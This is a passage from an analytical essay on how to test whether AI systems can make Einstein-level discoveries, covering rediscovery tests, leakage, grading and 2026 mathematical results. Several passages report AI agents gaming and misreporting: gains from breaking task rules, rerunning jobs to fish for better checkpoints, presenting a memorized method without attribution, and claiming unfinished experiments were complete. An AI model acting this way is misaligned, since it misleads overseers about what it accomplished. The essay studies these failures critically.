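Benrimoh and colleagues anticipated this problem and concede that a system could fail the test but still make discoveries when trained on today's much larger body of text. But they point out that people become experts with much less text than AI systems use. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in 50 years, and Hla's model was trained on several times that. The comparison suggests that current models learn inefficiently from text, although people also learn from their senses. It does not show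 that a larger model would fail the test.

A failure by a model of this size is weak evidence about larger ones. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was unreliable at simple arithmetic, yet within seven years language models were contributing to research mathematics. A useful control would be to give a pre-1900 model the exams that physics students passed in the 1890s. If the model fails those too, its failure to find relativity shows only that it can't do physics, not what separates Einstein from other physicists.

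Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930, on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for testing whether a model can rediscover relativity, but researchers could use such a model to test for later discoveries, such as nuclear fission in 1938.

Talkie's developers tried to filter out text from after 1930, but some later information still got into the model, including details about the Second World War. Old text is hard to date because a scan of an 1890 book may include an introduction from 1960, and library catalogues contain mistakes. Even if only 0.01 percent of Talkie's training text were too recent, that would be 26 million tokens, or about 200 books. Training the model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas if a present-day AI writes or grades the practice conversations.

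Leaks of later knowledge into the training text are much harder to recognize in science than in politics. If a model with a 1930 cutoff produces an accurate account of the Second World War, the text must have leaked, because nobody in 1930 could have known how the war would go. If it produces an explanation of how a uranium nucleus can split in two, the answer could be a remarkable inference or could come from a misdated textbook, and it would look the same either way. Testers would have to search the training text for the answer before running the test, and publish the text so that others could search it too.

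### Disguising a famous case

Testers can avoid the shortage of old text by using a modern model and disguising the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment of this type with a 20-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave the model two explanations of the same evidence and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted that evidence. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. They kept the real names in one condition and replaced every name in the others, where they either kept or removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

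| Choice | Real names | Renamed, with statistics | Renamed, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativistic mass or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names removed, the model did no better overall than guessing, which would get 50 percent. The researchers conclude that it behaved as if it were recalling the answers rather than judging them.

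The results for individual cases are less clear. The model chose correctly every time in the relativity case, even with the names removed. It may have judged that case well, but its other results suggest it more likely recognized the mathematics. If so, relativity, the most popular subject for rediscovery tests, is also the hardest to disguise. The made-up cases complicate the researchers' conclusion, because the model had no history to recall, yet its score still fell from 83 to 25 percent without the names. Real names must have given it other clues, such as what kind of thing each explanation involved. The experiment is good evidence that a model can seem to understand a discovery because it recognizes the words. But it covers one fairly small model and 60 trials per condition, and choosing between two explanations is much easier than inventing one.

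Testers could also make up a world with its own laws and ask a system to find them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) recommends such worlds alongside Hassabis's test. Nobody can have published the answer, and testers can create as many worlds as they need. But finding the laws of an invented world may not require a new concept. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a system could discover this by fitting a curve. To build a world that required a change as deep as relativity, a designer would have to think of such a change first.

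### Hindsight in the questions and leniency in the grading

A perfect dataset doesn't help if the question contains the answer. Benrimoh and colleagues warn about this repeatedly, but one of their own examples is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This is a consequence of relativity, and physicists in 1904 were not trying to explain it, although a few had come across related effects in their equations. The question would therefore reveal one of the theory's strangest results to the system.

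A tester can also reveal too much by supplying experimental results. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not make them faster, which was puzzling if light was a wave. This result is missing from the training data of a model with a cutoff in 1899, so the tester has to supply it. But doing so also singles it out as important among everything physicists were measuring at the time.

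Einstein had to choose his own problem. His 1905 paper on relativity begins with a magnet and a coil of wire. The current in the coil depends only on how they move relative to each other, but the theory of the time explained it in one way if the magnet moved and in another if the coil moved. Physicists had accepted this for decades. A test could include the magnet and coil in the dataset without pointing them out, and ask a broad question, such as how to improve the theory of electricity. This would be closer to Einstein's situation, but the system might fail because it spent its time on another worthwhile problem. Testers could also ask about the magnet and coil directly and report the two results separately, since a system that succeeds only on the direct question hasn't shown that it can find the problem itself.

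Grading has a similar weakness. A judge who knows relativity can read it into a vague sentence, and so can an AI judge, because its training data includes thousands of explanations that begin with similar sentences. Small errors also add up when testers run a system many times. If a judge wrongly passes 5 percent of bad answers and the system gives 100 bad answers, the chance of at least one false success is 99.4 percent.

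Testers can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which equations or predictions an answer must contain. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its tests in advance, used two judges and had people audit the verdicts. For relativity, testers could also mix passages by Lorentz and Poincaré, who came close to Einstein's theory but kept the ether, into the answers being judged. If the judges pass those as well, their standard is too low to identify what Einstein added.

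### One discovery and a general ability

Even an undisputed pass on special relativity would be only one success. Benrimoh and his co-authors think one success would be remarkable and five or ten extraordinary. By the standard 95 percent confidence interval, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent, and ten out of ten with one as low as 69 percent. These figures assume that the discoveries are equally hard, which they are not. For example, other physicists were already close to special relativity but much further from general relativity.

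A list of famous discoveries also leaves out dead ends. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists reported seeing it before others showed that it did not exist. A system that responds to every puzzle with a new theory might do well on relativity but also wrongly conclude that N-rays exist. A better test would mix real breakthroughs with questions that had no breakthrough to find, and count how often the system claimed one anyway.

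### Whether language models can make the leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the ability to leap to new axioms, the basic assumptions from which the rest of a theory follows. Einstein described this leap in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. He wrote that scientists can use logic to derive particular statements from axioms and compare them with experience, but can get from experience to the axioms only by intuition. One axiom of special relativity is that light has the same speed for every observer, which no measurement available in 1905 had proved. If Zahavy is right, a language model could become excellent at deriving consequences and still never propose an axiom like this.

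Shalyt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what AI has achieved, but they explain it by sorting discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI has produced many new solutions, such as predictions of how proteins fold, and some new equations, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. They know of no AI discovery that introduced a new principle or framework, like calculus or general relativity.

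They think AI lacks a good physicist's sense of which new ideas are worth the effort. They don't see creativity as the obstacle, since AI systems have already made surprising moves in games and solved open problems in mathematics. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", they write. Choosing among new ideas requires estimating how hard an idea will be to work out, how useful it might be and whether an experiment could refute it. Physicists rarely write these judgements down, so models have little to learn them from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, while Einstein worked for years on ideas that most of his colleagues did not share.

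If Zahavy is right, the crucial idea should never appear in a system's work, but if Shalyt and colleagues are right, the system may produce the idea and then drop it. Testers could therefore learn from a failed attempt by looking through the ideas the system rejected.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that allows a check of this kind. Researchers gave AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with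 more than half of their AI services budget unspent. This fits Shalyt and colleagues' explanation better than Zahavy's, although impressive ideas in AI research are very different from new axioms in physics. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents each produced a study over 12 weeks. About 20 percent of the agents' studies, or roughly 187, introduced a new method, concept or way of setting up a problem, compared with 89 percent of human papers. This standard is low, since nobody thinks that 89 percent of human papers make a leap like Einstein's. Left to themselves, the agents tended to choose small variations on existing tests, which again looks like a weakness in choosing problems.

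AI has not yet produced a new framework in physics, but this doesn't show that it can't, since hardly any human physicist has produced one in recent decades either. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI systems could find simple theories in made-up worlds and rediscover old ones, but still produced nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test. They also acknowledge that AI's recent emphasis on prediction reflects what people have chosen to build.

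Another reply is that Einstein's leap was less sudden than his drawing suggests. Shalyt and colleagues are right that he did not build general relativity from data about Mercury's orbit, but he did use the orbit to check his work. The equations he published in 1913 accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which the orbit departs from Newton's theory, and in 1915 he gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning them. A computer could also propose assumptions, derive their consequences and revise the assumptions after a failure. Shalyt and colleagues themselves propose a system that would do this with "temporary axioms".

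Some leaps also consist of dropping an assumption. The algebra of special relativity follows fairly easily once a physicist stops assuming that all observers agree on lengths and times. A program could try all 1,023 ways of dropping one or more of a theory's ten assumptions, but somebody would first have to write those assumptions down. Before 1905, few physicists would have thought to list "time is the same for everyone" as an assumption. Zahavy's argument is strongest here, because a system can't search through assumptions that nobody has put into words unless it can notice them on its own.

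### Withholding a recent method

The most practical substitute for the Einstein test is to withhold a recent discovery from a model's training data. A model whose data ends a month before a paper appears can still be trained on trillions of tokens, so it doesn't have to be small. The discovery will usually be far more modest than relativity, but testers can measure exactly how much it improved on earlier work.

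In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could repeat a past discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, in which the agents had to invent a new way of training language models. The human method withheld from them was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from the January 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. When developers train a model to write code, they often use only whether each attempt worked as feedback. SDPO also uses more detailed feedback, such as error messages. The model processes its attempt again with this feedback and learns from the difference between what it wrote and what it would write now.

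Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 hours on specialized AI chips and no internet access. Fable made no real progress. Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but its method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

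The percentage is

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

Suppose the existing method scores 40 points, SDPO scores 60 and the agent's method scores 47. The agent has gained 7 of the 20 points that SDPO gained, or 35 percent. That percentage would stay the same if all three scores were doubled or raised by the same amount. Zero percent means no improvement on the existing method and 100 percent means the improvement that SDPO's inventors made, whereas "35 percent of an Einstein" has no such reference points.

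The result still depends on the testers' choices. If they had started from a better existing method that scored 44 points, the same agent would have gained 3 points out of 16, or 19 percent. The unit is also specific to SDPO, so 35 percent of its gain can't be compared with 35 percent of another paper's gain, let alone with the advance made by general relativity. The percentage measures only the size of the improvement, regardless of where the idea came from.

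Chance can raise the percentage too. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good score. Fable wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In the example above, suppose that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five identical runs would then be about 2.3 points above average, so a method that does nothing would be credited with 12 percent of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye excluded gains of this kind. Testers can also avoid them by rerunning each finished method themselves and using the average score.

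This kind of test soon goes out of date. Before Epoch finished its write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO that it presented without mentioning the original. It had also searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of the model's score to memory.

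Yet models that knew the method still didn't match the original result, and neither did Fable when Epoch gave it the paper. A low score on the main test can reflect trouble carrying out an idea as well as trouble coming up with it. Testers could separate the two by always running a second group of agents that have the paper. If agents scored 35 percent without the paper and 50 percent with it, most of the shortfall would suggest trouble carrying out the idea, whereas a score of 100 percent with the paper would suggest that the trouble was coming up with it.

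Other groups report percentages of the same type, but with different endpoints:

| Test | 0 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's InnovationEval | Score of a strong existing method | Score of SDPO |
| Prime Intellect's speedrun | 3,290 training steps | 2,600 steps, the human record |
| Anthropic's supervision test | Score of a weak teacher model | Score of a strong model trained on correct answers |

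In a speedrun by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An agent that got down to 2,945 steps would have closed 50 percent of the gap to the human record, but only 44 percent if the gap were measured by speed, the share of the training completed per step. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled ones in the literature, so an agent can close much of this gap without discovering anything.

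In Anthropic's test, nine AI agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Results were scored on a scale where 100 percent is what the strong model achieves with correct answers to learn from. The agents reached 97 percent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two Anthropic researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best result was 23 percent, though they had not set out to invent a new method.

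## Judging AI by new discoveries

A system can't have memorized a discovery that nobody has made, so new discoveries avoid most of the leakage that affects rediscovery tests. But testers then have no known answer to check against and no record of how long people needed to find it. In 2026, AI systems contributed to several results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Announcements of such results tend to omit facts that would help show how capable the system is, such as how many other problems it failed to solve.

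### The Erdős disproof and the missing controls

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. A square grid works well if the distance is chosen well. On a large grid with a spacing of 1, a point away from the edges has 4 others at a distance of 1 but 12 at a distance of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős thought a grid was essentially the best arrangement, but in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a better one.

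Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician whom OpenAI consulted to verify the proof, called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had come close. People still had to rewrite the proof to make it clear.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, accepted the result but not the conclusion that the new model was much more capable than earlier ones. In *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argued that showing this requires controls, meaning evidence that earlier models could not do the same. Without them, the result might instead be due to OpenAI trying many open problems until the model solved one, the problem being unusually easy, or the company getting better at prompting.

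The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof. Hoel read the transcript and found few hints. Ma told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for some profound ideas, and had it develop one of them. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel compared the hint to Dumbo's magic feather, which the elephant didn't need in order to fly.

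The hint probably helped more than Hoel allows. A model told that the conjecture is false doesn't waste effort trying to prove it, and Erdős's reputation may have led people to try to prove it for years. But a company could supply the same hint automatically by telling half of its agents that a conjecture is true and the other half that it is false. A proper control would also have to prevent the older model from looking up the published answer.

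Controls matter because models with very different abilities can each solve a problem once. Suppose an older model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts and a newer model in 20 percent. With 300 attempts, the older model has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With ten attempts each, the chances are 10 percent for the older model and 89 percent for the newer one. Testers can detect this difference by giving both models the same prompts, budget and number of attempts, but readers can't detect it from an announcement of one success.

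### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000 for settling it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. In its agents' argument, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, shrinks and speeds up until the equations predict infinite speed within a finite time.

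OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's researchers, after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, set agents to work on all the open ones and a few others. They asked some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. They also tried easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours.

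The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents reached the solution. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have spent 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites The Guardian's figure of $15 million.

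GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the argument into Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though it allowed for further scrutiny. The check strongly supports the result, but the company whose model found the argument also ran the check, so "claimed solution" remains the safer description.

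Even the absence of leakage is disputed. The rumors concerned Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken the same route to Navier–Stokes that he and Alpöge had been following with the help of Codex and Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The rumors were also a hint that problems of this kind were within reach. Understanding AI reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

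In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company said the others could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as verified discoveries. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many questions the model attempted.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had more thorough outside checking. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's main mathematical library explain what they checked:

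1. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the library's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check matters more than it may seem, because a computer can verify every step of a proof of the wrong statement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned about this in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The fourth check guards against errors in the checkers themselves. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old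 Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) verified the code on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications.

It is therefore reasonable to call the Riemann hypothesis proved. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the statement to a larger family of functions, but the communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

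It is far less clear how much of the proof was Claude's work. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Business Today, citing the Guardian, reports that the collaboration lasted about six weeks. Alpöge's announcement did not specify the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* notes that it was also unclear how much computing power he used.

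Anthropic reported in August that Claude had also failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new result while trying. Howlett gave the same account in the Scientific American article *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Anthropic did not expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof.

A failure in August and a success in November don't provide the control that Hoel asked for, because the approach and the human guidance changed in between, and the model may have changed too. To separate their effects, a tester would give Alpöge's approach to the August version of Claude and run the November version without his guidance.

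Comparing AI's speed with that of humans is similarly difficult. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a draft proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. That is about 100 times as long as six weeks, but Masullo's draft was incomplete, and Alpöge had already done research on related questions. The six weeks also include only calendar time, not the amount of computing used.

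### Turning an anecdote into a success rate

The three results leave different questions open:

| Question | Erdős disproof | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many problems did people try? | Not stated | All open Millennium problems and a few others | Not stated, but an August attempt failed |
| What did it cost? | Not stated | Millions of dollars | Not stated |
| How did people help? | Reportedly only by rewriting the proof | Choosing the problem, moving agents, passing on ideas | Steering the research towards an approach |
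| Could earlier models do it? | GPT-5.5 Pro could, with hints | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who rated its importance? | Mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted | The Clay Institute, in 2000 | The Clay Institute, in 2000 |

OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes comes closest to providing a success rate, with a claimed solution to one of six open Millennium problems, or 17 percent. But that figure is a poor measure of the model because the problems didn't get an equal chance. OpenAI moved agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, which was a sensible way to find a proof.

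Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set is a fixed list of 68 open problems. AI systems solved 2 of them (3 percent) on a fixed budget and 5 (7 percent) across all attempts. The fixed-budget rate is better for comparing models because a company can't raise it by spending more, while the overall rate gives a better idea of what repeated attempts can achieve. Both rates are rough because there were so few successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for 2 out of 68 runs from 0.4 to 10 percent.

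Such a set becomes less useful as systems solve its problems, because later models may have seen the published solutions. The remaining problems are also likely to be harder, so a better model could have a lower success rate on them than an earlier model had on the full set.

### Fifteen open problems in science

Mathematicians can check a proof in Lean without knowing the answer in advance, but most sciences have no comparable test. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tried to get around this by asking scientists to write down beforehand what a good result would have to contain.

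Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 research problems that followed up their own published or forthcoming papers and had no known solution. For each problem, nine AI systems received the original paper, its code and data, the direction to pursue and all the conditions for success. They had internet access, suitable computers and no time limit. The researchers restarted a system up to five times if its work was unfinished.

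Each of the resulting 135 papers had to pass three tests. It had to be honest, for instance by reporting only numbers that matched its own records. It also had to include all the required material and meet the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. None passed all three. Only 21 passed the honesty test, 11 of them by GPT-6 Astra, and only one included all the required material.

Six of the 15 problems were in quantum computing or plasma physics, so the study is also a small test of research-level physics. One was to find where a theory of how crossing laser beams exchange energy in a plasma stops agreeing with simulations. The nine systems wrote 54 papers on these six problems, and none of the papers met every condition.

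A system could score zero without being completely unable to do research, because a paper had to meet every criterion to pass. GPT-6 Astra met 84 percent of the criteria for completeness and scientific success. If a paper had 20 such criteria and the system had an independent 84 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 3 percent of the time. Many of the failures were clerical. In 128 papers, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were inadequate. When the researchers required only 90 percent of the criteria for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra met the standard on 4 of its 15 papers.

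The study can't show how a human scientist would have done under the same rule, because no one had pursued these directions. But it found failures that would count as failures at any threshold. In 68 papers the systems claimed to have completed work they hadn't done, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check for missing results, but based it on the same faulty schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

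GPT-6 Astra was both judge and contestant. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), it graded every paper four times, giving written reasons and citing evidence for each verdict. Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with its verdicts on research direction in every case, but on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Bias toward its own work could explain some of Astra's lead, but not why it failed on all 15 of its papers.

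More running time didn't produce better papers. DeepSeek's system ran for a median of 19.5 hours and was among the weakest, while Inc. Russia reports a median of 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 submissions by hand. In 34 of them, the system had detected an unmet requirement but then used a weaker solution or only noted the shortfall. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found a similar pattern on 100 other research tasks, where systems often assessed a result correctly but didn't act on that assessment.

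The resources behind the 135 failures and the successes in mathematics differed too much to conclude that AI can do mathematics but not science. The 135 papers took 1,943 hours in total, whereas the Navier–Stokes agents may have used about 450 times as many. OpenAI also used a more capable model than any in the study and could move its agents to the problem that looked easiest. A fairer comparison would give one model the same budget for 15 open problems in mathematics and 15 in physics, all chosen before anyone ran the model.

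### Why importance is hard to measure

A success rate counts every solved problem equally, even though solving the Riemann hypothesis would matter far more than solving most others. Discoveries are usually weighted by citations, but these take years to accumulate. Sinatra and colleagues counted them after ten years, so on that schedule discoveries made in 2026 would be scored in 2036. Papers may also cite a result because an AI found it, not because they use it.

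Experts can judge sooner, but they may be judging different things. Quanta Magazine wrote that the Navier–Stokes result, if it held up, would be by a significant margin the most important proof AI had produced. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". Quanta ranked the result by the standing of the problem, while Gómez-Serrano judged it by what he learned from the solution.

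The importance of the Riemann hypothesis can be measured more concretely. Mathematicians have published hundreds of results that depend on it, and the proof secures them all. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the proof changes few of their expectations. They hoped above all for new methods. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas.

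Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains either. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford and Masullo's doctoral adviser, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Maynard was excited by the proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI.

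Such assessments can change once a result is explained. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in October. Human experts had worked through that proof, and a mathematician called its implications "staggering". One mathematician's description is weak evidence, but it suggests that a rating made on the day of an announcement is premature.

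The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, won general acceptance among mathematicians and stood for at least two years. Even if the Riemann proof had appeared in a journal on the day it was announced, the institute could not have considered it for a prize before November 2028. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute has not decided whether the proof qualifies, because it wrote its rules before anyone expected a solution of this kind.

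Testers who can't wait that long could ask experts to rate the importance of open problems before any system tries them. The Millennium problems already have such a rating, because the Clay Institute chose them in 2000, before it could know which ones AI would solve. Rating problems in advance removes the temptation to call one important because a system has just solved it. However, testers can't use these ratings to credit an unexpected method or a question that wasn't on the list.

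### Solving a problem and choosing one

Wolf's standard is to ask a question that nobody else has asked, so even an elegant proof would not meet it. The three successes are consistent with his view, since people had posed all three problems. The Clay Institute had published the exact versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI gave its agents.

People also decided which of these problems to pursue. OpenAI's researchers concentrated on Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Both decisions required judging what was achievable, which Shalyt and colleagues regard as the ability AI lacks. The published accounts do not show whether the systems would have made the same choices on their own.

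Wolf's distinction is less sharp inside a long proof. A mathematician who can't prove a statement directly has to invent other statements that would help, and choosing these well is a way of asking good questions. If Tao was right about what the Riemann hypothesis would require, either Alpöge or Claude had to come up with something new. Experts may be able to tell which of them did by studying the proof and the record of the collaboration. If it was Claude, Wolf's claim would need to be narrower, since a system would have shown it can find the right questions once given a goal.

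Claude's August result, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct, is a small piece of evidence against Wolf because it suggests that a system can reach a worthwhile result nobody requested. Claude also volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. But Claude found the result while failing at something else, which is very different from asking a question like Copernicus's.

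The Carnegie Mellon study also complicates Wolf's argument. The scientists supplied the questions, which by his account left the systems the easier part of the work, yet they still failed. About half of the problems did require the system to decide which experiment would answer a question, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. But the most common faults were ordinary ones that better questions alone would not have fixed, such as papers that didn't match their own code.

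To test Wolf's claim directly, a system and a group of mathematicians could each write 20 new research questions. Experts would rate them all without knowing who wrote which, and a decade later someone would check which had led to good work. The ratings would be available quickly, but the experts might favor questions that merely sound deep. The later check would be more convincing, but by then the system would be ten years out of date.

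### Musk, LeCun and two measures of intelligence

After Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity", a term for the point at which technological change outruns human control. Yann LeCun replied sarcastically on November 22 that we have superintelligence but still no "level-5 autonomous driving", even though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, 2026). A level-5 car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. LeCun added that companies have billions of hours of driving data, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training.

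Musk judged AI by the hardest problem it had helped to solve, while LeCun judged it by how much practice it needs to learn an ordinary skill. LeCun's measure is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence. By LeCun's figures, even one billion hours of data is 50 million times the teenager's 20 hours.

One reader objected that the teenager had had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours, which reduces the ratio from 50 million to 10,000. The objection is fair, but the teenager is still far ahead. It also doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which no teenager had proved, however much they had practiced.

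Another reader replied that superhuman self-driving cars already exist and carry paying passengers. That introduces a third measure, how well a car drives once it has learned, regardless of how much data it needed. A robotaxi could have fewer accidents than human drivers in the cities where it operates and still fall short of level 5, because it can't drive everywhere.

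## Rewriting a vague claim so that it can be tested

Musk and LeCun could both cite real evidence, and no future result would force either to concede, because neither had said in advance what would count as superintelligence. Forecasters avoid such stalemates by first writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a claim has come true.

### The eight steps

A person who wants to test a claim about AI and human genius has to do the following, in order:

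1. Name the construct, the property that the claim is about.
2. Choose the tasks.
3. Choose the people for comparison.
4. Set the threshold.
5. Set the budget and the allowed help.
6. Set the date.
7. Name the judge.
8. Publish the complete criteria before seeing any results.

If nobody names the construct, people can agree about every result and still disagree about the claim. Naming it also helps people notice when a test measures something else. For example, researchers designed Winograd schemas to test understanding. Each schema is a sentence whose pronoun is clear only to someone with everyday knowledge, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Programs weren't supposed to be able to solve them with statistics from large collections of text, but OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistics worked far better than the researchers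 had expected. A high score was therefore poor evidence of understanding.

A company that hasn't committed to a list of tasks can later report only the ones its system did well on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials included many benchmark scores but none for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so GDPval was the most relevant test it had. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. A fixed list also makes failures visible. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus called OpenAI's announcement of the problems its system solved "a numerator without a denominator" because it didn't list the ones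 the system failed to solve.

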